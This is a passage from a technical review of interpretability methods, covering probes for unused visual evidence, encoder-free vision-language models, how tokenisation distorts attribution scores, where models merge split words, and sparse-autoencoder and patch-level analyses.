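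But noise may make the probe, which was trained on clean pictures, detect evidence less often than it would on an ordinary picture without the evidence. Context in an ordinary picture can also suggest the answer. If an encoder has lost the colour of a lawn but still recognises grass, its tokens may support "green" anyway. The probe would then detect evidence that came from general knowledge, and b would be lower than the noise test suggests. Turning the pictures grey would test colour better, because any detection would then have to come from context.

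The labels may also inflate the estimate. The researchers merged the original labels to keep the list of answers short, so beige counts as white and octagonal as triangular. A model that calls an octagonal sign "round" is then marked wrong, while a probe trained on the merged labels can learn to associate octagons with "triangular". Some errors attributed to unused evidence could therefore be disagreements about what to call a colour or shape.

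An intervention by Veikherman and colleagues gives some independent support for the probe's results. They increased attention from the text tokens to the object's region. As expected, this corrected more of the errors in which the probe had found evidence (25.2%) than of the others (12%). But about three quarters of the errors in the first group remained, and the corrections in the second group must be either lucky changes or cases in which the probe missed evidence.

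### Coloured objects and fine print

The evidence that models leave information unused is better than the evidence that the connector or the language model loses it. Neighbours can change and reconstructions can fail without any relevant information being lost, but a probe that reads random colours from an encoder shows that the colour information is present. The 25-point gain from training a few attention heads is stronger evidence still, because the model itself then uses the information.

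However, these experiments mostly test for information that is easy to preserve. A small part of a red table is enough to identify its colour, so the colour can still be identified after the image has been shrunk a lot. The squares in a 12 by 12 grid are 43 pixels wide, while the digit in the footnote may be 5 pixels tall when it reaches the encoder. Even in *Grid2Matrix*, the encoders' advantage shrank as the details got smaller. At 8 pixels per square, the probes misread 31% of the squares for InternVL and 45% for Qwen.

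These experiments also all begin after the pipeline has resized the image. A probe on the encoder cannot distinguish a digit that the encoder discarded from one that resizing erased. Veikherman and colleagues' division has the same limit because their missing-evidence category combines losses from resizing, the encoder and the connector. Their 84.4% figure applies to LLaVA's errors about the colour, material and shape of labelled objects. On scanned pages with illegible footnotes, the share of the same model's errors due to unused evidence could be close to zero.

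A researcher studying the footnote should therefore start with the survival test on the resized page. If a decoder can read the digit there, the researcher should next train the same kind of decoder on the encoder's output and then on the connector's, using the same pages each time.

### Models without a vision encoder

Some recent models pass patches of pixels almost directly to the language model, so they have no separate encoder or connector that could lose detail. In *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?*, Ge, Li and Qiu (2026) compared such models with ones that have a pretrained encoder, using some tests that required reading documents.

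They measured how well each model predicts a text under three conditions: with the real image, with the image's patches shuffled, and with a plain grey image. The average loss is higher when the model gives the correct next token a lower probability. The difference between the shuffled and the real image,

layout information = loss (shuffled) − loss (real)

measures how much the model gains from the arrangement of the patches, which it needs for reading lines of text. The unit is the nat, equal to about 1.44 bits.

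In a small model with 323 million parameters, layout information on document images was 0.06 nats per token without an encoder and 0.70 with a frozen, pretrained one. A gain of 0.70 nats makes the correct token about twice as likely on average, while 0.06 makes it only 6% more likely. With the encoder, the model got 62% of the digits in the answers right from the surrounding text alone and 90% when it also had the image. Without an encoder, the image added only two or three percentage points.

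These small models without an encoder would probably fail a probe for printed digits. In Ge and colleagues' experiments, the benefit of an encoder came from its earlier training. They tested whether the single matrix that embeds each patch was the problem by cutting the patches from 32 to 16 pixels a side, which leaves each embedding a quarter as many pixel values to represent. This did not increase layout information on documents. Doubling the amount of training on text in images did not help either, nor did adding an encoder with random weights, at least over the first 8 billion training tokens.

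Larger models can learn to read without an encoder. On the same documents, three public families of encoder-free models, including the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4, had 0.53 to 0.76 nats of layout information, compared with 0.65 to 0.82 for recent models with encoders. When a small encoder-free model fails to read text that the pixels contain, the reason may therefore be that it has not learned enough.

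Falling training loss is weak evidence that this learning has happened. Between 1 billion and 40 billion training tokens, the small model's loss on documents fell by 0.83 nats, but replacing the image with grey never raised the loss by more than 0.11 nats. Nearly all the improvement came from better predictions of language.

The shuffling test can miss very small details because it moves whole blocks of 32 by 32 pixels. A footnote digit that fits inside one block stays intact and may not count as layout information. To check that digit, the researcher would still have to train a decoder on the patch embeddings, then probe the layers above them.

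## How the choice of units limits attribution, feature and circuit analysis

Like the shuffling test, many interpretability methods can miss small details, because they score, label or edit whole units such as tokens, patches or attention heads. They can fail to detect a property that the model represents if it is smaller than a unit, spread over several units or stored at an unexpected position.

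### One score per token

Integrated Gradients, a common attribution method, gives each token one score. It moves the token's embedding in small steps from a neutral baseline to its actual value and averages the gradient of the output over the steps:

score = (embedding − baseline) · average gradient

The dot product adds up the contributions of all the entries in the embedding. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) computes attributions this way, with the embedding of a mask token as the baseline. Keeping the contributions separate would not reveal which letter mattered, because the entries do not correspond to letters.

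Scores for patches and audio frames are just as coarse, since one patch can cover several characters of small print and one frame can cover parts of several speech sounds.

The model's output also comes in tokens. *Explanations of Large Language Models Explain Language Representations in the Brain* (2025) computed scores for each next word of a story. When a word had several tokens, the paper used the first token, or the second if the first decoded to an empty string. If "unpleasant" begins with the token "un", such scores explain only the prediction of "un", which could also have begun "unhappy".

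### Splitting one token into three

Suppose a classifier rates how negative a hotel review is. In "The room was small and unpleasant", removing "unpleasant" lowers the rating by 0.6 and removing "small" lowers it by 0.25. One tokeniser keeps "unpleasant" whole, and another splits it into "un", "pleas" and "ant". Assume the full sentence gets the same rating either way.

One way to score the tokens is to mask them one at a time and record the drop. Another is to compute Shapley values, which add the tokens in every possible order and average the change each one makes. The scores for "unpleasant" or its pieces then depend on how the classifier uses the pieces:

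| Method | One token | Three tokens, any two are enough | Three tokens, all are necessary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masking one token at a time | 0.6 | 0, 0, 0 | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 |
| Shapley values | 0.6 | 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 |

If any two of the three pieces of "unpleasant" are enough, masking one changes nothing, so all three score zero although the rating depends heavily on the word. In the Shapley calculation, a piece then changes the rating only when it is added second, which happens in a third of the orders, so each piece scores 0.2. If all three are necessary, each piece still scores 0.2, because it changes the rating only when it is added last. "Small" therefore ranks above every piece of "unpleasant", although removing "unpleasant" has more than twice the effect of removing "small".

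Attribution scores for tabular data show the same sensitivity. Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, showed that steps such as grouping numbers into ranges can substantially change Shapley-based scores for a fixed classifier. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) confirmed that most individual cases get materially different scores, though only 0.8% to 5.8% of predictions change. The overall ranking of features barely changed, so the problem mainly affects explanations of single cases.

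### How much splitting matters in practice

Zhao and Aletras (2024) measured the effect on text in *Comparing Explanation Faithfulness between Multilingual and Monolingual Fine-tuned Language Models*. They removed the highest-scoring tokens, recorded how far the model's confidence fell, and divided that drop by the drop obtained with random scores. A value of 1 means the attribution method did no better than chance.

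Multilingual tokenisers split words more often than those built for one language. In one dataset, the multilingual model XLM-R splits 26.1% of English words, compared with 7.6% for the English model RoBERTa. The more tokens per word a multilingual tokeniser produced compared with its monolingual counterpart, the worse attribution scores did on the multilingual model relative to the monolingual one, with a correlation of −0.91.

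That correlation is based on only six points, from three languages and two families of models. The three points with the most extra splitting all come from XLM-R, which is much larger than the models it was compared with, so model size could explain part of the pattern.

A second experiment is more convincing. Zhao and Aletras gave XLM-R the tokeniser of a French RoBERTa and new token embeddings to match. With Integrated Gradients, the value rose from 1.069 to 1.435, compared with 1.667 for the French model. It also rose with the other four attribution methods.

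The two tokenisers also cut words in different places, so the swap still does not isolate the effect of the number of pieces. *What Do Tokenizer Comparisons Measure?* (2026) proves that comparing two tokenisers cannot separate these effects. It adds a third tokeniser that produces as many tokens per word as one of the two but ignores word structure.

Splitting words into tokens may also have affected the test rather than the attribution scores. Removing one token deletes "unpleasant" if the word is a single token, but leaves two readable pieces if it is split into three. When Zhao and Aletras instead disturbed every token in proportion to its score, the gap between XLM-R and the French model nearly vanished for Integrated Gradients (1.101 versus 1.102).

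*ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) found that how much a tokeniser splits text does not predict how well attribution works. GPT-2's tokeniser splits Hindi far more than French, yet the highest-scoring tokens beat random sets of tokens 66% of the time in Hindi and 15.8% in French. The texts also differed between the two languages, and the French figure was 37.6% on translations of English reviews. Basu and Chakraborty conclude that splitting dilutes scores but is one factor among several.

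Splitting a word into several tokens can even help attribution if the pieces have meanings of their own, because a single token for the whole word would hide each piece's contribution. *Revisiting subword tokenization* (2024) found high attribution scores on negative prefixes and suffixes when models judged the sentiment of single words, and *Optimal Turkish Subword Strategies at Scale* (2026) shows similar examples in Turkish.

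Attribution scores often rank neighbouring tokens inconsistently. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) made ten slightly altered copies of a small language model and compared attention-based scores for 59 pairs of adjacent tokens. For 88% of the pairs, the order flipped more than 10% of the time. It would therefore be risky to rank one adjacent token above another, such as "un" above "pleas", on the basis of one model.

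### Where the pieces of a word come together

A probe's position matters as much as the size of its unit. When a decoder-only model reaches "pleas" in "unpleasing", it has not yet processed the rest of the word, so a probe at that position cannot identify the word with certainty. The whole word is available to the model only from its last piece onward.

*From Tokens to Words* (Kaplan, Oren and colleagues, 2024) compared 10,000 English words that Llama 2-7B splits with a matching set of nonsense words made by shuffling the pieces. A simple classifier using the model's representation of the last piece at layer 13 told real words from nonsense with 89% accuracy. Using the second-to-last piece of longer words, it reached only 61%. Some of the gap is unavoidable, because a nonsense word may look like a real one until its last piece.

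Kaplan and colleagues also split words that are normally one token, such as "cats", into pieces such as "ca" and "ts", and compared the activation at the last piece with the embeddings of all tokens. The closest match was the original word in more than 80% of cases at the best layer, and 93.2% of words matched in at least one layer. They describe this as an inner lexicon, a store of words that the model can look up from their pieces.

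Words that always take several tokens have no embedding of their own to compare with. For these, Kaplan and colleagues inserted the activation from the word's last token into a prompt for repeating a word. With activations from the best layers, the model repeated the right word in 64% of cases, but for 22.6% of the words it failed with every layer. They suggest that the inner lexicon may lack these words. But the model could fail even on words the lexicon contains, because it has to treat an activation from its middle layers as an input embedding and then spell out the word.

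In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) found that the tokens making up a word or name also become harder to identify from the activations at its last token. They trained linear probes to identify the current token and its neighbours from the activations of Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b. For Llama-2-7b, they tested the probes on 80,606 last tokens of multi-token words and on the names of 5,063 people, places and other subjects. In the early layers, accuracy dropped sharply at the last token of a word or name, both for that token and for the ones before it, but did not drop this way at other tokens.

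This effect, which Feucht and colleagues call erasure, is a loss of linear readability. By the injectivity theorem, the last activation still determines the whole token sequence, at least in exact arithmetic. But a linear probe can fail as if the information had been erased. For example, Llama-2-7b's tokeniser splits "northeastern" into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern", and a linear probe for the token "ort" might succeed at "ort" but fail at "astern".

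The drop alone is too unreliable to identify the model's stored words. Feucht and colleagues used it to search 500 Wikipedia articles and recovered about 1,800 sequences for Llama-2-7b. Of these, 44.9% were multi-token words or names, but the search found less than 2% of all such words in the articles. For Llama-3-8b, only 5% of the recovered sequences were such words or names.

### Patching the right piece at the right layer

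Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, used activation patching to trace how a model merges the pieces of a split word. They forced Llama 2-7B to read one-token words in two pieces and measured how closely the late-layer activation at the second piece matched that of the whole word. "Po" and "or" merged well into "poor", while "err" and "or" merged badly. Copying an activation at "or" from the "po" + "or" run into the "err" + "or" run shows when information about the first piece reaches the second.

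Patching at "or" had no effect before layer 1 (the network's second layer), because that position had not yet received anything from the first piece. Copying the attention output at layer 1 closed 53% of the gap between a bad merge and a good one, averaged over 6,409 pairs. Copying attention outputs in later layers had little effect, so a researcher who patched only the middle layers' attention could wrongly conclude that attention plays no part in merging.

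The right layer varies between models. Across twelve models, merging took one to five layers in models that encode position by rotating vectors, and five to ten layers in models that add a learned code for each position.

A model can also fail to merge the pieces of a split word. When Busigin and Pinter split "advanced" into "ad" and "vanced", the model predicted much the same next tokens as for the whole word. When they split it into "advance" and "d", the model predicted "raft" and "iet", as if the d had started a new word such as "draft" or "diet". They trained a linear probe to detect such failures from early activations, and it scored 0.97 on natural text, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The probe could help explain a negative result at the end of a split word, though they tested only words that also have a one-token form.

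Searching for circuits one component at a time can miss effects that several components produce together. In Busigin and Pinter's experiment, one attention head closed 17% of the gap and two others closed 7% as a pair, but all three together closed 39%. A search that kept only single heads with an effect above 20% would have missed all three. Sharkey and colleagues warn more generally that neurons, heads and layers are not natural units. One neuron or head often responds to several unrelated things, and one representation may span several layers.

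Attention maps have a related weakness because they usually label each position with its input token, even in deep layers. In *LLMs Explain't*, Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues (2026) found that activations in the middle layers no longer pointed in nearly the same direction as the token's original embedding. This does not prove that the token's identity is lost, because rotating every activation would also change its direction without removing any information. Their stronger result is that shuffling the embeddings still produced attention maps that looked linguistically plausible. The presence or absence of an expected link in an attention map is therefore weak evidence of whether the model has related two words.

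### Features that stand for tokens

A sparse autoencoder has a limited number of features, and training favours those that most reduce its total reconstruction error. Suppose a common token occurs at one position in 100 and a property of interest at one in 100,000. If a dedicated feature for either would reduce the error by the same amount at each occurrence, the token's feature would reduce the total error 1,000 times as much as the property's.

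Dooms and Wilhelm (2025), in *Tokenized SAEs*, estimated that 35% to 45% of the features in a published set of dictionaries for GPT-2 mainly rebuild common single tokens, and that almost 70% rebuild common pairs. They therefore added a lookup table L, which supplies a fixed vector for each token t:

rebuilt activation = D(z) + L(t)

The features z then only have to describe what the token alone does not predict. Fewer than 5% of features in the new dictionaries responded strongly to any single token, and the dictionaries rebuilt activations equally well with about 25% fewer active features. In a small blind rating, the features also seemed to represent more complex patterns.

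The table can also hide properties that depend only on the token, such as whether it starts with a capital letter. If the table stores such a property, the property may have no feature, so a search for it has to include the table.

In *Beyond Token Scale*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) used stretches of 32 to 512 tokens as the unit of analysis instead of single tokens. They averaged the activations of Qwen3.5-9B-Base over each stretch and trained dictionaries of 65,536 features on the averages. By their criteria, 34.8% of a random sample of features represented high-level concepts, compared with 17.2% for a standard dictionary trained on single tokens.

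Wang and colleagues also tested whether features could detect backtracking, where a model abandons one line of reasoning and tries another. Dictionaries often have a feature for the cue word "wait", but the word also occurs in sentences like "Please wait by the entrance". After they removed such cue words, token-level features detected less than 5% of backtracking cases, while averaged features detected 66%. Someone with only the token-level dictionary might have reported that the model has no feature for backtracking itself.

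Averaging over larger units, by contrast, can dilute information that only a few tokens carry. If only one token in 512 carries information about a footnote digit, averaging reduces its contribution to 1/512. A claim that no feature exists for a property therefore applies only to the dictionary and unit tested. An ordinary probe trained on the same activations is a useful check. If it succeeds, the dictionary has left the property out.

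### Vision tokens outside the target

Researchers often look for an object in the image tokens that cover it. Kumar S, Bhatt and Singh (2026), in *Where To Look?*, tested whether those tokens are the ones that matter. They gave CLIP a picture and a description, such as "the lady with the blue shirt", and recorded how well the two matched. Then they added noise to the picture and restored one activation at a time from the clean run:

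effect = (restored match − noisy match) / (clean match − noisy match)

Researchers compared each token's effect with the overlap between its patch and a box around the target. Across 100 samples, the correlation was only 0.062. In six larger vision-language models, it ranged from −0.02 to 0.09. Some tokens with a strong effect had patches entirely outside the box, so a search confined to the box would miss them.

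The low correlation exaggerates the mismatch, because the study measures overlap by dividing the area the patch and the box share by the total area they cover. A patch entirely inside a box 20 times its size scores only 0.05. One of the study's examples of a misplaced token has an effect of 0.718 and an overlap of 0.049, but a patch entirely inside the box could get the same overlap score. Measuring the share of each patch that lies in the box would avoid this problem.

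Removing whole groups of tokens gives a different picture. Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig (2026), in *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision–Language Models*, replaced about 8% of the image tokens entering the language model of LLaVA-1.5-7B with an average token. They then asked the model to draw a box around an object or to list the objects in the picture:

| Tokens replaced | Object located | Object named |
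|---|---|---|
| None | 35.3% | 58.1% |
| Random tokens | 35.1% | 56.6% |
| Highest Integrated Gradients scores | 15.8% | 44.0% |
| Tokens covering the object | 5.9% | 19.4% |

The object's own tokens mattered most, as *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (2024) had also found. Even the tokens that Integrated Gradients ranked highest mattered less. However, Schaumlöffel and colleagues kept only pictures in which the models stopped recognising the object once it was painted out, which excludes cases where the background was enough to identify it.

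The two studies are compatible. If several tokens carry the same information about an object, restoring one may have little effect even though removing all of them has a large effect, as with the pieces of "unpleasant". The studies also intervened at different stages, one inside the vision encoder and the other after it.

Which tokens matter also depends on the question the model is asked. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Isn't Knowing*, replaced the image tokens covering one of two objects shown to Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The model's accuracy at drawing a box around that object fell from 84.5% to 19.6%, but its accuracy at saying how the objects were arranged fell only from 96.1% to 94.8%. When they also replaced a ring of tokens around the object, accuracy on the arrangement question fell to 89.7%.

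The encoder mixes information between patches before this intervention, so the surrounding tokens may still have carried the object's rough position. The block of identical average tokens may also have marked where the object was. Either way, patching only the object's tokens would have suggested that the model barely uses the object's position to answer.

### Larger units, more positions and finer gradients

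The simplest remedy for split words is to choose the unit before computing scores. *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models* (2023) describes a software library that lets users mask whole words, phrases or sentences. In the hotel example, masking all three pieces of "unpleasant" together gives 0.6 however the classifier uses them.

Combining token scores afterwards is less reliable, because studies use different rules. *TokenShapley* (2025) adds the scores, *More Than Words* (2021) averages them and *Learning to Explain* (2026) takes the highest. For the Shapley values in the example, adding gives the correct 0.6, while averaging and taking the highest both give 0.2. For the scores from masking one token at a time, adding gives 0 or 1.8.

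Averaging activations over tokens can also weaken a signal. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) measured a direction for a model's assistant persona in 30 languages. The direction was shorter in languages that the tokeniser splits more finely. This link disappeared after the study controlled for each language's share of web text, but finer splitting was still associated with a direction less similar to the English one.

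A researcher can probe every position and layer to avoid missing a property at an unexpected position, then choose the best combination on one set of inputs and test it on another. A probe can also use all the pieces of a word and learn how to weight them. *LAMB* (2026), a study of a language model for Latin, compared using all the pieces with using only the first or last. The effect was not consistently related to how finely the tokeniser split words, so using every piece is a precaution that may not improve results.

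Finding a detail inside a patch requires smaller units. If a pipeline passes continuous values to the model, the gradient can continue through the patch embedding matrix W to the pixels:

pixel gradient = Wᵀ × embedding gradient

Resizing is also linear, so the calculation can continue back to the original scan. It cannot show detail that the pipeline deleted, because changes in the null space of W have zero gradient. For sound, the gradient can pass back through a spectrogram to the individual samples. In Whisper, this gradient is zero wherever the software has raised a very quiet sound to the minimum level it allows.

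Masking methods can also use smaller units, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Ten words can be masked in 1,024 ways, and 30 pieces in more than a billion. *The Query Channel* (2026) suggests that very fine tokenisation may therefore make it harder to recover accurate scores from a limited number of tests.

An ordinary language model has no gradient for letters, because it looks up embeddings by token number and a small change to a letter has no meaning in a lookup table. A byte-level model has an embedding for each byte, so each byte can have its own attribution score. Quantisers also block the gradient. A slight change in the sound or image usually leaves the code unchanged, so the gradient is zero, and at the boundary between two codes it is undefined.

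In those cases, the researcher can edit the raw input and run the whole pipeline again. For text, an edit may change how the tokeniser splits a word. Llama-2-7b's tokeniser splits "Hawaii" into two tokens but "hawaii" into four, so if lowercasing the word changes the output, the cause could be the lost capital or the different split. Forcing "Hawaii" into four tokens would help separate the two effects.
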